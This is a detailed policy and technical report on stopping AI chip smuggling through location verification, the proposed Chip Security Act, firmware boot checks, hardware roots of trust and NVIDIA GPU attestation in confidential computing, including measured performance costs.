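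Every sale between the factory and the final user is an opportunity to divert chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a case in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) reports an estimate that over 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows the true figure, because the estimates start from the schemes investigators have found. If investigators had found 50,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 100,000 with half the trade hidden and 500,000 with 90% hidden.

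### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A chip with a certified key can give evidence of where it is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes time $T$, the distance $d$ between landmark and chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{vT}{2}$$

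where $v$ is the speed of the signal. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, $d$ is at most $200 \times 10 / 2 = 1{,}000$ km. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay.

A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, though a slow one may only reflect network congestion. Routing the traffic through a computer in a permitted country doesn't help the smuggler, because that computer has to forward the nonce to the chip and wait for the signature.

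A chip could be somewhat farther away than the figure of 200 km per millisecond implies, because radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. Someone who built such a link could be up to 1,500 km away and still answer within 10 milliseconds. This makes little difference for a landmark in Singapore, which is more than 2,000 km from mainland China. Ruling out the mainland is harder in Taiwan, where parts of the west coast are within 200 km of it, and would take a round trip of about 1.3 milliseconds or less.

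The time a chip spends signing also adds to the measured delay. If a chip takes 5 milliseconds to produce a signature, the fibre calculation can only show that it is within 500 km, even if it is in the next room. Some protocols avoid this by having the chip send a quick reply computed from a secret number and sign the whole exchange afterwards.

All of this assumes that the key has never left the chip. If someone extracts it, a cheap computer in Singapore can reply in place of a GPU that is running in Shenzhen, and the timing will look perfect. The firmware that uses the key also has to be sound, and the landmark has to be where its operator says it is. Each GPU has to be checked separately, since a reply from one doesn't locate the other seven in the same server. A GPU that never connects to the internet can't reply at all, which is suspicious in a commercial cloud but normal in a classified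 facility.

Even a correct location may not show who benefits from a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving a US company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. Timing replies helps verify only the location. Location is still useful, because a chip that turns up in the wrong country gives investigators a lead.

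### What CSET found

In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare five types of tracking method: in-person inspection, inspection by mail, inspection by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimating location from the networks a chip connects to, and timing a chip's replies, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

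An effective method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The others failed the security criterion, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of the two surviving methods and the number of diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This is strong evidence for the ranking, but it depends on which possibilities the team built into the simulation, and it doesn't show how much smuggling would stop. Feldgoise called the deterrent effect unknowable and said that timed replies have serious limitations.

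CSET therefore favours timed replies, supplemented by a small number of physical inspections. An inspector can see whether a GPU that does not reply is broken or missing, which no landmark can do. Somebody still has to follow up the alarms, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, has extremely limited resources. A system that raised thousands of false alarms could leave BIS worse off.

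### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to making checks of this kind compulsory. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence authorisation bill. The House's final version includes the Chip Security Act, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days, but as of 9 December the bill was not yet law.

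The fullest public statement of how the act would work is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June. Negotiators softened a companion measure on chipmaking equipment before December, so they may have changed details here too. The June text would require exported data-centre AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. It allows:

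- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, with conditions on who controls and repairs the chips;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

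Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. The duties would fall on chip designers such as NVIDIA but not on a foundry that only manufactures, and they would not apply to chips inside the United States. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the June deadlines would fall as follows:

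| Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rules, with mechanisms required on exports | one year | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses whether to strengthen the mechanisms | two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | two years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

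Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the original bill of May 2025 set 180 days for the main requirement. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so the company under inspection could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. In the March committee text that Rehman quotes, the final rules had to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June text weakens the act further by changing this to something the rules "may" include.

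Industry opposes the act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

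Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but other evidence supports it. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, says that timed replies have already been demonstrated on NVIDIA H100s. In December 2025, NVIDIA also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The association may be right that nobody has tested tracking on millions of chips against determined smugglers, but the claim that tracking is "infeasible" is harder to defend, particularly because the June text would let Commerce accept audits instead.

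### The H20 dispute

China's government has treated the same mechanisms as a possible security risk. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that, according to American experts, NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

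NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors for remote access or control. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected kill switches, arguing that hackers would eventually find and exploit them. But *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*, in Tom's Hardware, describes US officials weighing built-in location tracking for high-end chips, which probably did not reassure Beijing.

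Software can locate a chip without controlling it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location software based on timed replies would confirm a chip's approximate region without revealing which models it trains or what data it processes. This is true if the software does only that, but a foreign customer has to take the manufacturer's word that the firmware does nothing else and that a later update won't add other functions.

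Some supporters of tracking want to go further. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* discusses a future in which regulators could remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places, and Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or hardware changes for location checks, but that wording does not forbid Commerce from requiring either.

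Allied buyers face a milder form of China's problem, since their GPUs might also have to respond to servers that a foreign government trusts. The June text would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws. It doesn't specify who would run the landmark servers or whether the host country could inspect the firmware that responds to them.

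## Checking firmware when the machine starts

The certified key in a GPU proves the chip's identity but not which firmware the chip is running. Firmware is also much easier to change than circuits, because an administrator can often rewrite it in minutes without opening the server. Firmware starts before the operating system, so altered firmware can hide from security software that runs later. Engineers therefore check firmware as the machine starts, beginning with the lowest layer.

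### Blocking code and recording it

Secure boot prevents code without a valid signature from running. The manufacturer signs each firmware release, and the chip holds the matching public key, or a hash of it, in fuses or read-only memory. When the power comes on, code in read-only memory checks the signature on the next program and starts it only if the signature is valid. That program checks the next one, and so on. A failure is easy to notice because the machine won't start, or starts from a backup copy.

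Measured boot records the measurement that each stage takes of the next, but doesn't block anything. Servers need both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot accepts any release with a valid signature, however old, unless somebody has revoked it. Measured boot identifies the release, but altered code keeps running until somebody reads the record and acts on it.

A server usually keeps this record in its TPM, the security chip that also helps identify it on delivery. Software can't write a value of its choice into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only submit a measurement, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

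$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, and the register starts at zero. If the firmware, bootloader and operating-system kernel have measurements $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, the register ends up holding

$$R_3 = H(H(H(0 \,\|\, m_1) \,\|\, m_2) \,\|\, m_3)$$

A toy version of this calculation multiplies the old value by 10, adds the measurement, squares the result and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

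| Measurements submitted, in order | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (3), bootloader (5), kernel (8) | 9 | 4 | 73 |
| Firmware (3), kernel (8), bootloader (5) | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| Firmware (3), altered bootloader (2), kernel (8) | 9 | 25 | 22 |

The verifier expects 73, so it detects both the swapped order and the altered bootloader. The altered bootloader can't erase its own measurement, so it can only hide the change by submitting a false measurement that brings the total back to 73. This is easy in the toy version, where submitting 89 turns 25 into 73. With SHA-256, finding such a number would take around $2^{256}$ attempts. Restarting the machine clears the register, but then the firmware measures the bootloader again.

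The final value doesn't show which stage went wrong, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the value in the register. The log can be stored in ordinary memory because, if anyone edits it, the two values will no longer match.

### Making the key depend on the firmware

Many smaller components have no TPM. For these, the Trusted Computing Group designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which gives a device a different key if its firmware changes. The chip has a secret $s_0$ in its fuses. At start-up, read-only code hashes the first layer of firmware, $L_1$, and computes

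$$s_1 = F(s_0, H(L_1))$$

where $F$ is a one-way function. The code blocks access to $s_0$ until the next restart and passes $s_1$ to $L_1$. That layer computes $s_2 = F(s_1, H(L_2))$ for the next layer and erases $s_1$ before handing over. Each layer generates its signing key from the secret it receives.

If an attacker alters $L_2$, its hash changes. The altered layer then receives a different secret, so it can't produce the old key, and it can't compute $s_1$ from that secret. A legitimate update also changes the key, so each layer signs a certificate that links the next layer's new key to its hash. The manufacturer's certificate covers the first layer's key, so makers keep that layer small and avoid changing it.

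DICE also helps a device recover from some break-ins. If an attacker exploits a bug in $L_2$ and copies $s_2$, the corrected version of $L_2$ will receive a new secret that the attacker doesn't know. This doesn't work if the attacker also obtained $s_1$ or $s_0$.

### The other computers in the server

An AI server contains several kinds of processor that run their own firmware, and a clean result for one is no evidence about the others:

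- The CPU's firmware sets up the memory and starts the operating system.
- Each accelerator has its own start-up sequence, which NVIDIA's GPUs can report in an attestation.
- The network card can often read and write the server's memory directly, so altered firmware could copy data out of it.
- The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the motherboard that lets administrators run the server remotely.

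The BMC matters because it can control the rest of the machine. It has its own network connection and stays on when the server is off. It can restart the server, show the server's screen to a remote user and, often, install firmware on other components. An attacker who controls the BMC may be able to reinstall altered firmware even after the owner has wiped every drive.

In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, AMI software that many server makers use in their BMCs. The flaw let a remote attacker get past the login by forging part of a web request. The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Owners can reduce the risk by keeping BMCs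 on a separate network, but an intruder inside that network could still reach them.

### Who can inspect the root of trust

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) records whatever measurements it receives, so it depends on the first code the CPU runs to send accurate ones. If the TPM is a separate chip, someone with physical access may be able to reset it and send it the measurements of a clean start. A root of trust inside the processor does not expose the wiring used in this attack. Most processor makers have their own, but outsiders can rarely read the design.

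Caliptra is an open alternative that chip makers can build into data-centre processors. CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the project, says on its *Caliptra* page that Caliptra is meant for CPUs, GPUs and TPUs and provides identity, measured boot and attestation. The group's 2025 conference presentation, also titled *Caliptra*, names AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founders, which settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. All four design AI chips, so the companies that govern Caliptra also sell products that depend on it.

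A chip that "contains Caliptra" can use it in one of two ways, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*. In the first, the chip maker's own read-only code still runs the start-up and Caliptra takes the measurements. In the second, Caliptra controls the start-up. A buyer should ask which one a chip uses, because the first leaves more closed code to trust.

OpenTitan, which Google started and the non-profit lowCISC hosts, is an open design for a complete security chip. Pavona is a newer library of open components that chip makers can combine. GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes and certifies chip-security standards, launched it in May 2026. GlobalPlatform (2026) lists two reference designs that have gone to manufacture: a standalone chip and a block for processors made of several dies. Pavona's twelve founding members include Meta, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent but not NVIDIA or AMD, so mainstream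 GPUs probably won't include Pavona soon.

| Option | Who can inspect the design | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Anyone can read the specification, but most chips are closed | Many models have security certificates |
| Maker's own | The maker and anyone it admits | Varies, and often confidential |
| Caliptra | Anyone, though the chip around it is usually closed | NCC Group audited an early version |
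| OpenTitan | Anyone | Open to public scrutiny; certification depends on the finished chip |
| Pavona | Anyone | "Certification-ready", with no certificate named at launch |

Tenstorrent's chief executive calls Pavona, the last entry, "certified" in the launch announcement, but GlobalPlatform describes it only as aligned with certification requirements.

Few buyers have the expertise to review an open design, and they can't review a closed one at all. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, created a review scheme called S.A.F.E. to help with both problems. A device maker pays an approved security firm to examine its firmware. The firm publishes a short signed report containing the hash of the version it examined, so a verifier can check that a machine started that version.

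NCC Group followed the scheme's requirements when it audited Caliptra version 0.9 for Microsoft (*Public Report*, 2023). Caliptra has since reached version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance says has new cryptographic circuits and a broader security subsystem. The 2023 audit is therefore weak evidence about a chip that uses the current version.

### How approved firmware goes wrong

Secure boot would not have blocked the flawed AMI software, because the server makers had signed and released it themselves. Measured boot can reveal such a version, but only if the verifier's list marks it as outdated.

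Publishing a fix doesn't help much if an attacker can reinstall the old version. BlackLotus, malware that ESET analysed in 2023, got past secure boot on fully updated Windows computers by installing an older Microsoft bootloader with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier but had not yet revoked the old copies. Some chips prevent this with a counter made of fuses. A security update blows another fuse, and the chip then rejects any release numbered below the new count. Blown fuses can't be restored, so the owner can't go back if the update is faulty.

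Attackers can also steal the signing key. In 2023 a ransomware group leaked files from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. The security firm Binarly found that the files included keys for Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot, covering 116 MSI products. Boot Guard stores a hash of the key in fuses, so MSI could not simply replace the keys in machines it had already sold. Firmware signed with a stolen key passes secure boot, but measured boot can still expose it because its measurement won't match that of any approved release.

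Unfamiliar measurements often have ordinary explanations. A server builder may have customised the firmware, or a component maker may not have published a reference value for its latest release. Staff who need the machine running may then accept its current measurements as the new reference, and if somebody has already tampered with the firmware, they will have approved the tampered version. Buyers can avoid this by requiring signed reference values for every component as a condition of purchase, though someone still has to keep the list current.

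### Signature checks that nobody can update

Owners can update most firmware, but not the read-only start-up code set at the factory. Much of this code checks signatures made with RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or with elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could forge both kinds. If the read-only code supports only RSA, no update can add another algorithm. A later stage could check a newer kind of signature, but an attacker who can forge RSA signatures would replace that stage. Spare fuses can hold a new key, but it must still work with the old algorithm.

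Newer algorithms also need more memory. A 3,072-bit RSA signature takes up 384 bytes, while one made with the largest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard, takes up 4,627. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of classified and military systems to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms faster. NSA (2026) singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because they may be impossible to update after purchase. Buyers who ignore this advice may have to replace the hardware.

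Factoring has progressed quickly but is still far from breaking the keys that current firmware normally uses. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit RSA number in September with the help of the company's AI model. Until that month, the record was 829 bits. By the usual estimate for the best published method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much. Old devices with 1,024-bit keys are therefore in real danger, while 2,048-bit keys are safe from this method, though perhaps not from a better one.

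US agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Officials have not described the discoveries. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had been briefed, and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Yet the NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, which would be strange advice if RSA had already been broken. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still recommended moving quickly.

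*NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, so their use will be discouraged but still allowed. NIST will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). A June 2026 executive order requires US agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures by 2031, when a server bought in 2026 could easily still be running.

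Putting one new algorithm into read-only memory could recreate the problem. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model in July broke test keys for HAWK, a candidate for a future NIST signature standard, in a few hours on one server. Anthropic's further results in November lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA. NIST (2026) assessed those results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. NIST's confidence is a good reason to keep adopting ML-DSA, but a chip that will run for ten years should have an alternative.

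Hash-based signatures are a natural choice because their security depends only on the strength of a hash function. One such scheme, LMS, suits firmware because makers sign relatively few releases. However, the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. Carelessly restoring a backup can cause such reuse, which can let an attacker forge signatures. A cautious design would require both an ML-DSA and an LMS signature on every release, so that an attacker would have to forge both.

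For machines already in use, measured boot offers some protection, since forged firmware still has a different hash from the genuine version. But the machine also signs its attestation report, and an attacker who can forge that signature can fake the measurements. Before buying its next machine, Luxembourg's computing centre could ask which signature algorithms each processor's read-only code supports and whether the processor can sign its reports with a quantum-resistant key.

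## Asking a running AI chip to prove its state

Remote attestation lets the agency in Luxembourg ask a GPU for a signed report of the firmware and settings it is running. NVIDIA introduced this with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, as part of a mode called confidential computing. The mode also encrypts data travelling between the GPU and the rest of the server. NVIDIA has published little about how the mode works, and the most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). The team, from IBM and Ohio State University, intercepted messages between NVIDIA's drivers and an H100 and compared them with NVIDIA's patents, talks and open-source code.

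### One attestation of an H100

The GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that covers a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. In the setup that Gu and colleagues examined, NVIDIA's driver and the verifier both run inside the confidential virtual machine. An attestation goes as follows:

1. The GPU starts. It contains several small processors that start in turn, and each runs only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature.
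2. The GPU computes an attestation key. The factory burned a secret device identity key into the chip's fuses. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to get the attestation key, much as DICE does. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.
3. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for the attestation key and the device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a chain to match.
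4. The verifier checks every signature in the chain and asks NVIDIA's online revocation service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of the certificates.
5. The verifier obtains a report signed with the attestation key and containing the nonce it sent. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board.
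6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for those two versions. A manifest is a signed list of reference values with its own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
7. The verifier compares each measurement with the values that the manifests allow. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
8. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and programs can start running on it.

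The certificate chain and the nonce rule out counterfeit GPUs and replayed reports, but outdated firmware is harder to catch. The verifier fetches the manifest for the firmware version listed in the report, so an old VBIOS with a known flaw can still match its manifest. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the revocation service also covers the certificates used to authenticate the manifests. Until NVIDIA revokes a flawed version's certificate, the agency has to keep its own list of acceptable versions.

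The manifests are public, so a verifier outside NVIDIA can do the comparison itself, though it still has to rely on NVIDIA for the reference values. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows entries for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network cards and switches.

The sample query for the revocation check in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* omits the nonce and turns off verification of the reply. This is fine for a trial, but if the agency copied the query into its verifier, a dishonest operator could intercept it and return an old or forged answer.

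### Why the processor has to report too

An operator could attach a genuine GPU to an ordinary virtual machine and read the agency's prompts before the driver encrypts them. The GPU's report would still be valid, because it contains no measurements of the processor or the software running on it. The command that switches the GPU to its ready state also comes from the virtual machine, so altered software could send it without running the checks. For these reasons, Intel (2026) does not regard a GPU as a complete TEE and recommends attesting the processor and GPU together.

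Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, combines the two reports. A program in the confidential virtual machine collects evidence from both chips and sends it to Intel. Intel checks the processor's report, which includes measurements of the virtual machine, and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA returns a signed result. Intel checks the signature, puts both results in a single token, and signs the token for the relying party.

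The relying party needs to check more than the overall GPU result. In a sample token that Intel publishes, the GPUs pass, but the status of the processor's security updates is "OutOfDate", with six advisories attached. Under a policy based only on the overall GPU result, the relying party would accept this machine.

The link between the two reports depends on the software in the virtual machine, which collects the GPU's evidence and opens an encrypted session with that GPU. Altered software could forward a report from a sound GPU in another server, so the agency must compare the virtual machine's measurement with a reference value that it registered in advance. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires operators to register the hash of the virtual machine's image before they release production keys. The template also disables remote login and administrator command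 lines inside the virtual machine.

Those restrictions matter because encryption doesn't protect data from someone who can log in. In Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing applications across many servers, an administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data, even though both chips pass attestation. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures the AI application separately and gives it decryption keys only if the application, the virtual machine and the GPU all pass. The system also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. An agency that leaves remote login enabled for repairs loses much of the protection.

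### Encrypting the traffic between processor and GPU

The driver and the GPU use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, to set up their encrypted session. SPDM defines how one component requests another's certificates and measurements and how the two agree on a secret key. The driver and an H100 derive 44 keys from one shared secret, for different directions and kinds of traffic.

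The processor's TEE prevents the GPU from reading the virtual machine's private memory. To send data, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both chips can reach. The GPU copies the encrypted data from there and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Results return the same way. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that this traffic uses AES-GCM, a form of encryption that also detects changes. For message number $i$ with contents $P_i$, the sender computes

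$$(C_i, T_i) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(i, P_i)$$

where $K$ is the key, $C_i$ is the encrypted message and $T_i$ is an authentication tag. If an attacker changes part of $C_i$, the tag no longer matches. The receiver keeps its own count of messages, so replaying an old one doesn't work either. If somebody records message 7 and sends it again when the receiver expects message 8, the receiver checks the tag with $i = 8$ and rejects the message.

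A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), removes the need for bounce buffers. Once the virtual machine has verified a GPU, TDISP lets the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the connection in hardware. The processor and the GPU must both support these standards, and any switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic. Adoption is still early. Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

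SPDM is further along in adoption. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM support in several of the company's network cards and its sixth-generation NVLink switch chip. AMD also uses SPDM. A verifier can therefore request evidence from different makers' devices in the same way, but it needs each maker's reference values to interpret that evidence.

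SPDM signatures may also need replacing with quantum-resistant ones. NVIDIA (2025) lists only one signature algorithm, based on the P-384 elliptic curve, for the devices its SPDM guide covers.

### What outside researchers could and could not check

Gu and colleagues tested one H100 attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. They first looked at the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Normally an administrator of the host machine can read many of them. The researchers wrote a program that tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the register area, with and without confidential mode:

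| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 positions) |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Confidential mode cut the number of positions returning a value from about 333,000 to 1,042. Some of these must stay readable so that operators can manage the GPU. NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do, so the team couldn't tell whether any of the 1,042 reveals something sensitive, and asked the company to explain them. The scan tested only reading, so it doesn't show which registers an administrator can still change.

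The team then traced six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Traffic | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Contents encrypted, but message headers and queue positions readable |
| Memory transfers through the control processor | Contents encrypted, but timing can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents encrypted, but the host can see when a new error arrives |
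| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | Mostly protected, with some queue information exposed |
| Commands to erase used memory | Signed but readable, and the "finished" signals have no protection |
| Programs, user data and model weights | Unknown, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed |

The exposed message headers are the most worrying of the confirmed problems. An attacker who controls the host can find the queue by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address. The headers then show when the driver sends a command and can help identify the type of command. The attacker can't change the command itself without detection, but can alter the queue positions so that the GPU skips a command, repeats it or runs it out of order. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity. They do not report using this weakness to read a model or change its answers.

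Programs, user data and weights travel through CUDA, the software that runs computations on NVIDIA GPUs. This path matters most to a model's owner, but the team couldn't fully inspect it. The researchers saw CUDA fetch encryption keys, which suggests that it protects the data, but they could only infer the rest. Measurements on a newer GPU partly fill this gap. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) recorded 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB while 8.25 GiB of data moved from a Blackwell GPU to the processor, so bulk data in that direction was evidently encrypted. Weights travel from the processor to the GPU and are probably encrypted by the same method.

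Closed firmware also hid other steps. NVIDIA's talks and patents differ on which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report, and the researchers could not observe the full start-up sequence. They reported their findings to NVIDIA, and newer software may have fixed some of the leaks. But a buyer who can't read the firmware has to trust NVIDIA about what a correct measurement represents.

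### Many GPUs and the Blackwell generation

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. On Hopper servers, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches for this mode, but left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance. Someone who tapped those connections inside the server could therefore read or alter data passing between GPUs.

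Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink traffic as well, and one confidential virtual machine can include up to eight GPUs. Attesting a single GPU has not changed, and NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* refers readers to the Hopper instructions. For servers with several GPUs, Intel's service accepts up to eight per request and returns a separate result for each GPU. Checking all 1,008 GPUs in Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI would take at least 126 requests.

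The separate results are useful when only one GPU fails. Another of Intel's sample tokens shows a server where one GPU passes and a second fails because its driver and VBIOS versions don't match the manifests. Intel suggests the relying party could quarantine the failing GPU. If the GPUs are already sharing data, stopping the whole virtual machine would be safer, because the failing GPU may have received part of the model or its inputs.

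Connecting many servers remains difficult because confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that GPUs in different servers normally use. The data has to pass through each server's CPU instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows down work across servers, which a supercomputer may depend on heavily. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the company's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack.

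### What confidential mode costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured how much output a server loses in confidential mode. They used a two-socket Intel Xeon 6767P server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and ran each workload with and without confidential mode on the same machine and disks. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than a third of the server's output. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

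| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| 72-billion-parameter model, one GPU, modified serving software | About 1%, with a worst case of 6.5% |
| 120-billion-parameter model, one GPU, standard software | 1.7–2.8% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Same model, eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
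| Same model, eight GPUs, 256-token answers | About 14% |
| Training, eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% more time |
| Training, eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

The serving figures show lost output per second. The summary of the paper gives 10–13% for training, which leaves out the 8-bit result.

Part of the slowdown comes from sending commands. Each time the processor starts a job on a GPU, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the serving software issued about 185 commands per step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Grouping commands reduces this delay. A synthetic test took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when the processor sent every command separately, but 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one group.

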